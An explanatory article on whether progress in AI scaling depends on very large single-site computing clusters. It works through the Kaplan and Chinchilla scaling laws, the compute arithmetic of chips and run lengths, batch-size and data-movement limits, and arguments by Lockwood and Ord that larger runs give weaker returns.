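# Whether AI scaling depends on very large computing clusters

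## What scaling laws say, and how cluster size enters them

AI scaling means improving AI models by using more computation to train them. Since about 2020 it has been the main strategy of the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The computation takes place on clusters, which are groups of AI chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one model at the same time. In the past two years the biggest sites have grown in capacity from roughly 100,000 chips to more than a million.

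People who study AI disagree about whether further progress needs very large clusters, meaning about 100,000 or more current AI chips at one site. Some argue that the best models require such a cluster and that a developer without one will fall behind. Others think these clusters are no longer worth building, because added computation now brings too little improvement. Still others think that total computation matters but its location does not, since a developer can spread one training run over many sites. People on all sides refer to scaling laws, a family of formulas that relate a language model's quality to the resources that go into it.

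### Pre-training and loss

The classic scaling laws describe only pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict a large body of text. The model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

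Loss measures prediction error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a large sample of text. A loss of zero would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.25 to about 10.5%.

Users care about what a model can do, and loss is only a proxy for it. In Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*, Nathan Lambert defines scaling laws as a regression of test loss on computing resources. He cautions that nobody knows clearly how a fall in loss changes a model's behaviour.

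### The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas

Researchers find a scaling law by training many models of different sizes, recording the loss of each and fitting a curve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They arrived at three formulas:

- L = (N₀ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and data is plentiful
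- L = (D₀ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens and the model is large
- L = (C₀ / C)^0.050, where C is the training compute and the developer divides it well between model size and data

L is the loss, and N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that depend on details such as how the software cuts text into tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, used to train one model. Each formula is a power law, meaning that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and doubling the compute multiplies it by about 0.97. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from these trends at the top of the range they tested, but noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

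The exponents are very small. Toby Ord, a philosopher, builds an argument about poor returns on them in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. Their formulas implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for about two years and trained very large models on roughly 300 billion tokens each. GPT-3, for instance, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

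Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different division after training more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They traced part of the disagreement to a flaw in the earlier method. Kaplan's team had planned every run for the same number of tokens and used losses from partway through to estimate how a shorter run would do. A run that is designed to stop early lowers its learning rate (the size of each adjustment) in time for the end, and so finishes with a lower loss than a long run shows at the same point. The earlier method therefore underrated short runs. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula instead:

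L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the term with D is the extra loss from a finite amount of training. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

The best division of compute between parameters (N) and training tokens (D) follows from a short derivation. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to run the text through the model and four to work out the adjustments, so C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed C, D = C / 6N, so a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Raising N therefore reduces the penalty for limited model size but increases the penalty for limited data, and loss is lowest where the two effects balance. At that point, N grows as C to the power β / (α + β). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*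 (2025) reports that α and β are nearly equal in practice, so N and D both grow as roughly the square root of compute and the ratio between them barely changes.

That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one of 1 trillion. Putting D = 20N into the expression for compute gives C ≈ 120N², so compute grows as the square of model size. Ten times the compute therefore supports a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

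Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This is good evidence about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens, though, as they acknowledged, it rests on only two runs at that scale.

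Developers now often choose to depart from the rule. A smaller model is cheaper to run each time someone uses it, so a company may prefer to train a small model for far longer than the formula recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-3. The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original fit, cites later work in which better data lowered it. Twenty tokens per parameter remains the usual baseline for research on scaling.

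### What ten times the compute buys

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, provide a recent fit that makes the arithmetic easy. Their main subject was DiLoCo, a method for training one model on chips with slow connections between them. For comparison they also fitted a law to ordinary data-parallel training, in which each group of chips processes part of every batch of data and all the groups combine their updates at every step. Every model had 20 tokens per parameter, and the result was:

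L = 18.129 × N^−0.0953

A model with 1 billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train and has a predicted loss of 2.52. With ten times the compute, the model can have about 3.16 billion parameters, and the predicted loss falls by about 10% (3.16^−0.0953 ≈ 0.90), to 2.25. Another tenfold increase in compute allows 10 billion parameters and lowers the predicted loss to 2.02. The Kaplan exponent of 0.050 gives a similar cut of 11% for each tenfold increase in compute.

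The fit has no floor term and uses only small models, with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters to check it. The table compares the measured losses of these larger models with the formula's predictions.

| Parameters | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Loss from the formula | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2.0 × 10^20 | 2.45 | 2.460 |
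| 2.4 billion | 6.9 × 10^20 | 2.31 | 2.326 |
| 4 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.20 | 2.224 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.02 | 2.090 |

The gap widens from 0.3% at 1.3 billion parameters to 3.5% at 10 billion. A floor would produce such a gap because, unlike a pure power law, the curve would flatten as it approached the floor. Less careful tuning may also have contributed, since the team searched extensively for good training settings on the smaller models but used predicted settings for the two largest.

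If α and β are both about 0.35, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor, E. That is about a 10% cut in total loss when the loss above the floor is about 30% of the total. As models improve, that share shrinks, and so does the percentage cut in total loss, even if the formula holds exactly.

Applying these results to current models requires a long extrapolation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 40,000 times the compute of the largest run in the table. The figure of 10% per tenfold increase is therefore a guide to the slope of the curve at small scale and probably an overestimate for the largest models.

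### How compute depends on chips

The formulas contain the size of the model, the amount of data and the total compute. Nothing in them refers to a cluster, or to where the chips stand. Cluster size enters through a separate identity:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed in use × duration

Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit of computing capacity, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. A developer that trains on 100,000 H100s for 100 days, using 40% of their speed, would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat below the estimate for Grok 4. Ten thousand H100s would take 1,000 days to reach the same total. Two sites with 50,000 chips each would take 100 days, provided that the connection between them did not reduce the share of speed in use. The scaling law predicts the same result for all three runs.

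In practice, clusters of different sizes differ in training time and efficiency. A 1,000-day run would produce a model that competitors had long since passed. Chips do no useful work while they wait for data from other chips, which lowers the share of their speed in use, so the network matters. The number of chips that can usefully work on the same training step is also limited. That limit depends on the critical batch size, the amount of data per step beyond which more data speeds up learning very little.

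Epoch AI has used this identity to split past growth in training compute, looking at frontier models from 2018 onwards. Its median estimates are that the number of chips per run grew by 1.69 times a year, the duration of runs by 1.53 times and the speed of each chip by 1.41 times. Training compute as a whole grew by about 4.2 times a year. The three factors multiply to only 3.6 because the records for some models lack one or more of the figures. Epoch AI left out the share of chip speed in use because the evidence was thin, with estimates for only 22 models and a rise of about 1.1 times a year.

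More chips thus account for about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The share rises to 48% when Epoch AI counts only the five largest models at each point in time, so the largest models have relied more on bigger clusters. The other sources of growth do not require a bigger cluster, but training runs cannot keep getting longer at the current rate for very long. If their length grows 1.53 times a year, a three-month run would become a two-year run within five years.

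### The largest sites today

Epoch AI's newest ranking, from late November 2026, covers 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. The last column shows total computing capacity in H100-equivalents, not the number of physical chips, which are now often several times faster than an H100.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
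|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, for OpenAI | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, for Anthropic | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 was the first site to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents, in September 2024. Larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that one of them, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, will have a power capacity of 2,263 MW in 2028.

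These figures are upper limits on cluster size. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 km of one another as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them, and an operator may divide a site among many users and tasks. The estimates are also rough, with power figures falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

If SpaceXAI gave all of Colossus 2 to one run for 100 days and used 40% of its speed, the run would total about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. Under the fit by Charles and colleagues, this tenfold increase would lower the loss by about 10%, or by less if the loss has a floor.

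### What "weaker returns" can mean

The claim that scaling brings weaker returns can mean several things, and the lack of a very large cluster matters differently for each.

They may mean that the scaling law itself fails, so that more compute lowers the loss by less than the formula predicts. This would happen wherever the chips were located. It would hurt the owners of the largest clusters most, since they have paid for the most compute, and it would shrink their advantage over everyone else.

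If a developer splits a training run over several sites, the model may learn less from each operation. The curve then keeps its shape, but the developer needs more compute to reach any given loss. Because the curve is so shallow, even a small penalty in loss takes a lot of compute to make up. On the data-parallel fit above, a developer whose model ends with a loss 1% too high would need about 23% more compute to close the gap.

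Or they may mean that a developer moves along the curve more slowly. The law still holds and each operation is as productive as before, but the developer has fewer operations to use. At the historical growth rate of 4.2 times a year, compute rises tenfold in about 19 months. A developer that could only double its compute each year would need about 40 months, so it would reach the same 10% cut in loss 21 months later. A shortage of large clusters can slow a developer in this way, or make each unit of progress more expensive, but it cannot make the scaling law fail.

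The phrase "diminishing returns" is similarly ambiguous. In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner wrote in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* that language models seemed to be gaining less and less from additional data. He cited a Bloomberg report that Orion, a new OpenAI model, had fallen short of the company's hopes. The independent writer Gwern replied in the comments, "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Power laws have diminishing returns built in, and developers knew this when they planned their models. In the example above, going from 1 billion to 3.16 billion parameters takes about 1.1 × 10^21 additional FLOP and lowers the loss by 0.26. Going on to 10 billion takes ten times as many additional FLOP and lowers it by 0.23.

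Gwern argued that only a result worse than the power law predicts would be news. Gwern makes the same distinction in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, which says that "diminishing returns" properly means returns below an extrapolation of the known laws. Such returns would weaken the case for building larger clusters, unlike the diminishing returns built into the power law, which companies had already taken into account when they decided to build the clusters.

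A disappointing model alone is not enough to tell which of these has happened. Gwern listed several explanations that fitted the reports of 2024. The training runs might have gone wrong, or the models might have learned less from their data than expected. The models might have predicted text as well as the law implied without doing better on reasoning tests, which would mean that the law had held but the link between loss and usefulness had weakened. Or a shortage of data centre capacity might have kept developers from training on 100 times the compute of GPT-4, the size of the step between earlier generations. Gwern wrote that modest gains would have been no surprise if the new models had received only ten times as much. The press accounts were too vague to establish which explanation was right.

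## The case that very large clusters are needed

Although the scaling laws do not depend on where the chips stand, many people who build or study large models think that a leading developer needs a very large cluster at one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues against this view but describes it as the conventional wisdom of the field. The argument has four premises:

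1. Models still become more capable when developers use more training compute.
2. A training run can last only a few months, because competitors keep releasing better models and chips go out of date.
3. The compute in a run therefore depends on how many chips can work together, which means chips at one site.
4. Few developers have enough chips at one site.

If all four hold, developers with very large clusters will train the best models, and progress will slow down wherever such clusters are scarce.

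The companies that build the biggest sites act as though they accept much of this. Epoch AI cites Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that his company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Crusoe, a data centre developer, says that its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. But spending is ambiguous evidence, because companies also use these sites to serve customers and run many smaller experiments. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts slower growth in training runs and explicitly assumes that developers will find no efficient way to train across scattered sites.

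The scaling laws support the premise that more compute still helps, though each tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 10% or less. Very large clusters are needed only if that gain is too large for a developer with a tenth of the compute to match with better methods or data. Measurements of loss cannot show whether it is, and the record of recent large models is a better test.

### Chips and months

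Suppose that a developer runs 30,000 H100s, a large cluster by the standards of early 2024, at 40% of their speed for four months, or about 10.4 million seconds:

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.04 × 10^7 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

To reach 10^27 FLOP in the same four months, a developer needs about 241,000 H100s. The cluster of 30,000 would take about 965 days, or 2.6 years. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes of run.

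| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for a four-month run | Time on 30,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 24,000 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 5 × 10^26 (estimate for Grok 4) | 121,000 | 16 months | 5 months |
| 10^27 | 241,000 | 32 months | 9.5 months |
| 5 × 10^27 | 1,206,000 | 13 years | 4 years |

Newer chips reduce the number needed. The chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so about 96,000 of them could complete the run of 10^27 FLOP in four months. The share of their peak speed that chips reach during training matters just as much. Epoch AI has found shares between 17% and 55% in its records of notable training runs. At 55%, the same four-month run needs 175,000 H100s, and at 17% it needs 567,000, about three times as many.

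### Why developers do not simply train for longer

The arithmetic supports the need for a very large cluster only if the developer with 30,000 chips cannot wait 32 months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and software risk becoming obsolete and no company wants to release a model that is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* allows for runs of two to nine months, to reflect a trend towards longer runs.

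If the compute of the largest runs kept growing at its historical rate of 4.2 times a year, it would rise about 44-fold in 32 months, from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to about 2 × 10^28. A developer that started a run of 10^27 FLOP today and took 32 months to finish it would have used twice the compute of Grok 4, but about a twentieth of the compute of the largest runs by then.

A developer would finish a long enough run sooner by starting later. Suppose a run would take T years with today's chips and methods, and these improve by a factor of g each year. A developer that waits w years to start will finish after w + T / g^w years. Some delay leads to an earlier finish whenever T is greater than 1 / ln g. If only chip speed improves, at its past rate of 1.41 times a year, waiting helps only for runs longer than 2.9 years. If better methods also halve each year the compute a run needs, the threshold falls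 to just under a year.

Ageing chips are a poor explanation for why training runs last only three or four months. Improving methods are a better explanation, because a developer can add new chips halfway through a run but cannot easily change the model's design. Competition is the most important reason. Epoch AI notes that nothing fundamental prevents a longer run as long as the model fits in the chips' memory, although the operator must handle chip failures.

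The limit on run length is therefore commercial, and it depends partly on other developers having very large clusters. If such clusters were scarce for everyone, the largest runs would grow more slowly, and a developer would fall less far behind during a run of a year or more. The premise is sound for a company competing today, but weaker for a government laboratory that can accept an older model, or if nobody can build at the largest scale.

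### Why a larger batch soon stops helping

A developer might also process more text at each step. With a larger batch, a run needs fewer steps, so the chips exchange results less often and slower connections between them do less harm. This works only up to the critical batch size.

At every step, the training software uses the batch to estimate which adjustment to the parameters would lower the loss. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, and averaging over more text makes it more accurate. Once the estimate is accurate enough, further text adds almost nothing. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the cost with a formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018:

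D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

D is the number of training tokens a model needs to reach a given loss, D_min is the smallest possible value of D, B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size. D divided by B is the number of steps. The table shows D and the number of steps for three batch sizes.

| Batch size | Tokens needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 1.1 times the minimum | 11 times the minimum |
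| Critical | 2 times the minimum | 2 times the minimum |
| Ten times critical | 11 times the minimum | 1.1 times the minimum |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by 82% and raises the compute by 82%. Another tenfold increase cuts the steps by only 45% and multiplies the compute by 5.5. A larger batch would not help the developer with 30,000 chips, because the same chips would have to process more tokens.

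Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained hundreds of small models to see how the critical batch size changes with scale. It grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and did not depend on the size of the model. Larger runs can therefore use larger batches, but the growth is slow. A run with ten times the compute uses only about 3.2 times as many tokens, so its critical batch size is about 1.8 times as large.

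If a developer uses ten times as many chips for the same number of months, it can form only about 1.8 times as many data-parallel groups. Each group must then contain about 5.6 times as many chips, and those chips must split the model itself, either by layers or by dividing the large tables of numbers (matrices) that the model multiplies. Chips that divide a matrix have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications. According to Epoch AI, developers do this only over very fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink, which joins chips in the same server or rack. This is the strongest technical reason for keeping chips close together, but it applies only within a group, because separate groups exchange results only once per step.

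More recent work gives a similar rate of growth. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, replaced the data term of the Chinchilla formula with one term for the batch size and another for the number of steps:

L = E + A / N^α + B / M^β + C / K^γ

Here M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps, and B and C are fitted constants. For a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch shrinks the M term and enlarges the K term, so one batch size gives the lowest loss. Schaipp fitted the formula to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and steps from an existing set of training runs, and found that the best batch size grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.57. Batch sizes within a roughly fourfold range around the best value waste at most 5% of the compute. Schaipp also warns that the result may depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns each estimate into an adjustment.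 The runs used the standard optimiser, AdamW, and there is evidence that a newer one, Muon, tolerates larger batches.

### Memory and experience

Very large models also need a lot of memory. A model with 15 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 30 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 375 of them to hold the parameters, and training needs several times more space for intermediate results. Volunteers with a few chips each therefore couldn't train such a model by each keeping a full copy. But a few thousand chips would be enough to hold a copy, so the memory requirement doesn't show that 100,000 chips are needed at one site.

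Some forum analysts of compute add that money cannot quickly buy the skill of operating at scale. They say rivals took a year or more to catch up with GPT-4 because few of them had clusters of the right size, or staff who had trained such a model before. Operating at scale is hard, since failures that are rare on a thousand chips become routine on a hundred thousand. But outsiders cannot easily test this explanation, and several developers did catch up, which suggests that experience gives only a temporary lead.

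### The data-movement limit

The owner of a very large cluster faces limits too. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated how large a three-month training run can become before the chips spend too much time waiting for data. Their simulator searches through ways of dividing a simplified language model among chips and picks the fastest. The baseline case uses H100s in servers of eight, with faster links inside servers than between them. They set the limit at the run size where the share of chip speed in use drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

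That point came at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, and at about 7 × 10^28 FLOP for a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. This happens because each chip's share of a step shrinks as more chips take part. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows each takes about 2d³ operations and involves moving about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data movement by only four, so a chip with small enough pieces spends most of its time moving numbers.

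Extra chips still help beyond this point, but less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the share of the chips' speed in use to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the cluster would then multiply its output by 1.6 to 1.7.

Latency, the delay before a message arrives, sets a harder limit. A dense model with N parameters trains on about 20N tokens, which takes 20N / B steps with batches of B tokens. Each layer of the model needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, and each of the four involves at least one delay. The run can finish in the time available only if

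N ≤ (training time × B) / (80 × number of layers × latency)

A model with 120 layers, trained for three months on batches of 4 million tokens with a latency of 9 microseconds, can have at most about 400 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding chips would not raise this limit.

Both limits are rough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their closed-form estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, and they left chip failures out of the simulation. They also assumed the critical batch size grows only as the sixth root of training compute. With a faster growth rate published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the limit for dense models rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Epoch AI later used a rate close to the one Bergsma and colleagues measured and got a limit of about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

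For now, developers run short of chips long before data movement limits them. A training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months would take about 6.4 million H100s at 40% of their peak speed, more than four times the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking. If data movement did become the limit, owning the largest cluster would be less of an advantage, because each additional chip would add less.

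### Why a later design goes beyond the limit

Epoch AI's article on decentralised training describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, on 10 gigawatts of chips at 23 sites. That run is 2.5 times the dense limit of 2024, though the two calculations rest on different assumptions.

| Assumption | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, baseline | Epoch AI's later design |
|---|---|---|
| Chips joined by the fastest links | 8 H100s | 72 chips of the GB200 generation |
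| Batch size | About 4 million tokens | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Model | Dense, about 15 trillion parameters at the limit | Sparse, 72 trillion parameters with 4 trillion in use per token |
| Tokens per parameter in use | 20 | 500 |
| Share of chip speed in use | At least 80% of what one chip can sustain | 30% of the theoretical peak |
| Coordination within a site | Simulated | Taken as solved |

Batch size makes the most difference. At the 2024 limit, a batch of 4 million tokens implies about 75 million steps in three months, or about a tenth of a second per step. The later design needs 1.8 million steps and allows 4.8 seconds for each. Its chips do far more arithmetic between exchanges, so data movement takes a smaller share of the time. With the faster batch growth mentioned above, the 2024 simulator would also have put 5 × 10^28 FLOP well within the efficient range.

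The dispute is over whether a batch of 1.1 billion tokens would work. Epoch AI took that figure from the square-root law of Bergsma and colleagues, whose training runs used on the order of 100 billion tokens. The design uses 2,000 trillion, about 20,000 times as many. Schaipp's formula, extrapolated equally far, gives a best batch size of about 300 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens, so the 4 million assumed in 2024 looks low, but 1.1 billion is untested. Large batches also use more compute. By the formula of Bergsma and colleagues, a run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of tokens, so 5 × 10^28 FLOP would achieve only what 2.5 × 10^28 could achieve with small batches.

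The later design also addresses only the additional delay between sites, not the movement of data within a site, which is what the simulator mainly models. It would therefore not refute the 2024 limit even if its network worked exactly as planned.

### Few developers, one site

Few developers have enough chips for the largest runs, and the number needed keeps changing. Each of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking has at least three times the capacity that a four-month run of 10^27 FLOP requires. Developers do not have to own these sites, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use sites that other companies own. Colossus 1, the largest site in September 2024, would need 9.5 months for the same run at the size it had then, so a developer that keeps all its chips can still fall out of the leading group.

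The argument is weakest where it moves from chips that must work together to chips that must be at one site. Critical batch size, memory and the need for fast links explain why each group of hundreds or thousands of chips must be close together, but not why all the groups must be on the same campus. Groups that process different parts of a batch exchange results only once per step, and a step in a very large run may take seconds. Some developers already train across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classes Grok 3 as trained at one site and GPT-4.5 as trained by OpenAI across many. A reply to the forum forecast of slower scaling makes the same objection, noting that Google had already trained Gemini in several data centres.

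## The case that very large clusters no longer pay

Other critics dispute that argument's first premise, that developers gain enough from more training compute. Most of them accept that more compute still helps a little, but doubt that the gain is worth the price. If they are right, a developer without a very large cluster loses little, even if it cannot spread a training run over several sites.

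### Trouble and expense

Glenn Lockwood worked on Microsoft's largest training clusters and now works for VAST, a data-storage company. Lockwood (2026) draws on that experience in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* to argue that very large models are painful to train and costly to run. The piece is a written version of a short conference talk, which he calls part fact, part extrapolation and part opinion.

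Developers have trained their largest models on the newest chips, with equally new processors and network cards. Once training began, rare faults appeared that factory tests had missed, and engineers met undocumented error messages. Specialists had to watch the run day and night for weeks or months. The model's learning can also go irreversibly wrong, and the company then loses weeks of work.

Large models are also expensive to run. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it charged 15 times as much per token as it did for GPT-4o, its mainstream model, and it withdrew GPT-4.5 within months. If OpenAI earned the same margin on both models and one copy of GPT-4o fitted on a server with eight H100s, as Lockwood assumes, a copy of GPT-4.5 would have needed about 120 chips. Both assumptions are guesses. A company can recover some of the cost of a large model without selling access to it,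 by using its output to train smaller ones.

Lockwood contrasts GPT-4.5 with OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through problems in writing before answering. Users received the reasoning model much better, and he infers that OpenAI trained it on an older, smaller cluster. His evidence is circumstantial. The two models were released close together, and Microsoft had not announced a second giant machine. He also says GPT-4.5 was trained on one giant cluster, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists it among the models trained across many sites. If that list is right, the poor reception of GPT-4.5 is evidence against very large models, but not specifically against very large sites.

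Lockwood also looked at data from about two dozen production training runs, which suggested to him that developers now train moderately sized models on moderately sized clusters for hours or days. He does not identify the developers, and a sample this small could easily miss the few companies that train the largest models.

Lockwood explains the continued building mostly as sunk cost. Microsoft bought the land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in mid-2023, just after GPT-4 had shown what scale could do, and he expects the site to be completed in 2026. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* supports the idea of a lag, since Epoch AI expects larger projects to take longer from start to product. But sunk cost better explains why a company finishes a site than why it enlarges one. Epoch AI projects that the Wisconsin site's capacity in 2028 will be about five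 times the 450 MW that Lockwood gives for a single Fairwater supercomputer. Microsoft may want the extra capacity for serving customers, which would fit Lockwood's argument.

Lockwood concedes that large clusters still train models faster. A run that takes a month on 10,000 chips takes three days on 100,000, for roughly the same chip-hours and cost. Engineers watch the run for days instead of weeks, and they find out sooner if the model is failing. The time saved shrinks if the larger cluster needs a larger batch. Suppose the 10,000 chips used a batch a tenth of the critical size, and the developer makes it ten times larger to keep 100,000 chips busy. By the formula Bergsma and colleagues use, the model then needs 82% more tokens, and the run takes about five and a half days.

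That is still a big gain in speed, and speed is central to the case for very large clusters. Ten clusters of 10,000 chips could finish ten experiments in a month by running them side by side. One cluster of 100,000 could run them one after another in about the same time, so each result could shape the next experiment. Lockwood's argument is therefore stronger against giant models than against giant clusters. It also predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. But a strong new model is evidence against his argument only if much of its strength came from a larger training run.

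### The price of halving the loss

Toby Ord's argument would apply even if every large run went smoothly. In *The Scaling Paradox*, on the website of Forethought, he rearranges the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to show what a given improvement costs. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss means doubling the accuracy. Loss falls with compute to the power 0.050, which gives:

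accuracy ∝ C^0.050, and therefore C ∝ accuracy^20

Doubling the accuracy requires 2^20 (about 1.05 million) times as much compute. Ord finds the same factor on the original graph, where loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. The table repeats the calculation for the other two resources, each time assuming the developer has plenty of the other.

| Resource | Exponent of loss | Resource grows as accuracy to the power | Increase needed to halve the loss |
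|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.050 | 20 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 13 | about 9,100 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 11 | about 1,500 times |

Computer scientists rarely call a problem practical when the compute it needs rises this steeply. Ord adds that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, but they do so at every level of accuracy, so the exponent stays at 20.

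The arithmetic is right, but halving the loss is a bigger change than it sounds because loss is logarithmic. The model typically gives the correct token a probability of 0.25% at a loss of 6 and 5% at a loss of 3, which is 20 times higher.

The floor matters as well. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of the Chinchilla formula with total compute as its only input:

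L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

No model can get its loss below 1.7, so no amount of compute could halve the 2.55 predicted for a model trained with 10^20 FLOP. For this reason, Ord regards the Chinchilla results as even worse news than the pure power law. But a developer can only reduce the avoidable part of the loss, the part above 1.7, and halving that takes about 88 times the compute. Ord estimates that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute. An increase of that size lowers total loss by 19% under Kaplan's exponent, but it lowers avoidable loss by 48% under the formula with a floor. Ord describes both steps as very perceptible leaps.

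Test scores measure the effect of compute more directly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and separated the effect of compute from the effects of release period and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer (the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) by 0.79. At that rate, a model that scores 50% rises to 69%, and one that scores 90% rises to 95%, halving its mistakes.

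The same data give Ord some support. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from the main developers into a smaller and a larger half by training compute. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 in the smaller half but by only 0.47 in the larger half. An increase of 0.47 takes a score of 50% to 61%. The difference between the halves is suggestive at most, because each has only 61 models and the compute figures for some of the largest models are rough.

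People have misjudged such gains before. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that critics in 2020 dismissed GPT-3 as a colossal waste because it was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 but scored only moderately better.

Ord does not conclude that scaling has stopped paying. He notes that early enthusiasts saw enormous room to spend more, and that systems able to do a large share of human work would justify enormous costs. Income may also rise faster than technical quality, so income from each model could pay for the next until power, chips or data ran out. On his argument, the future of scaling therefore depends on whether customers will pay for each further step.

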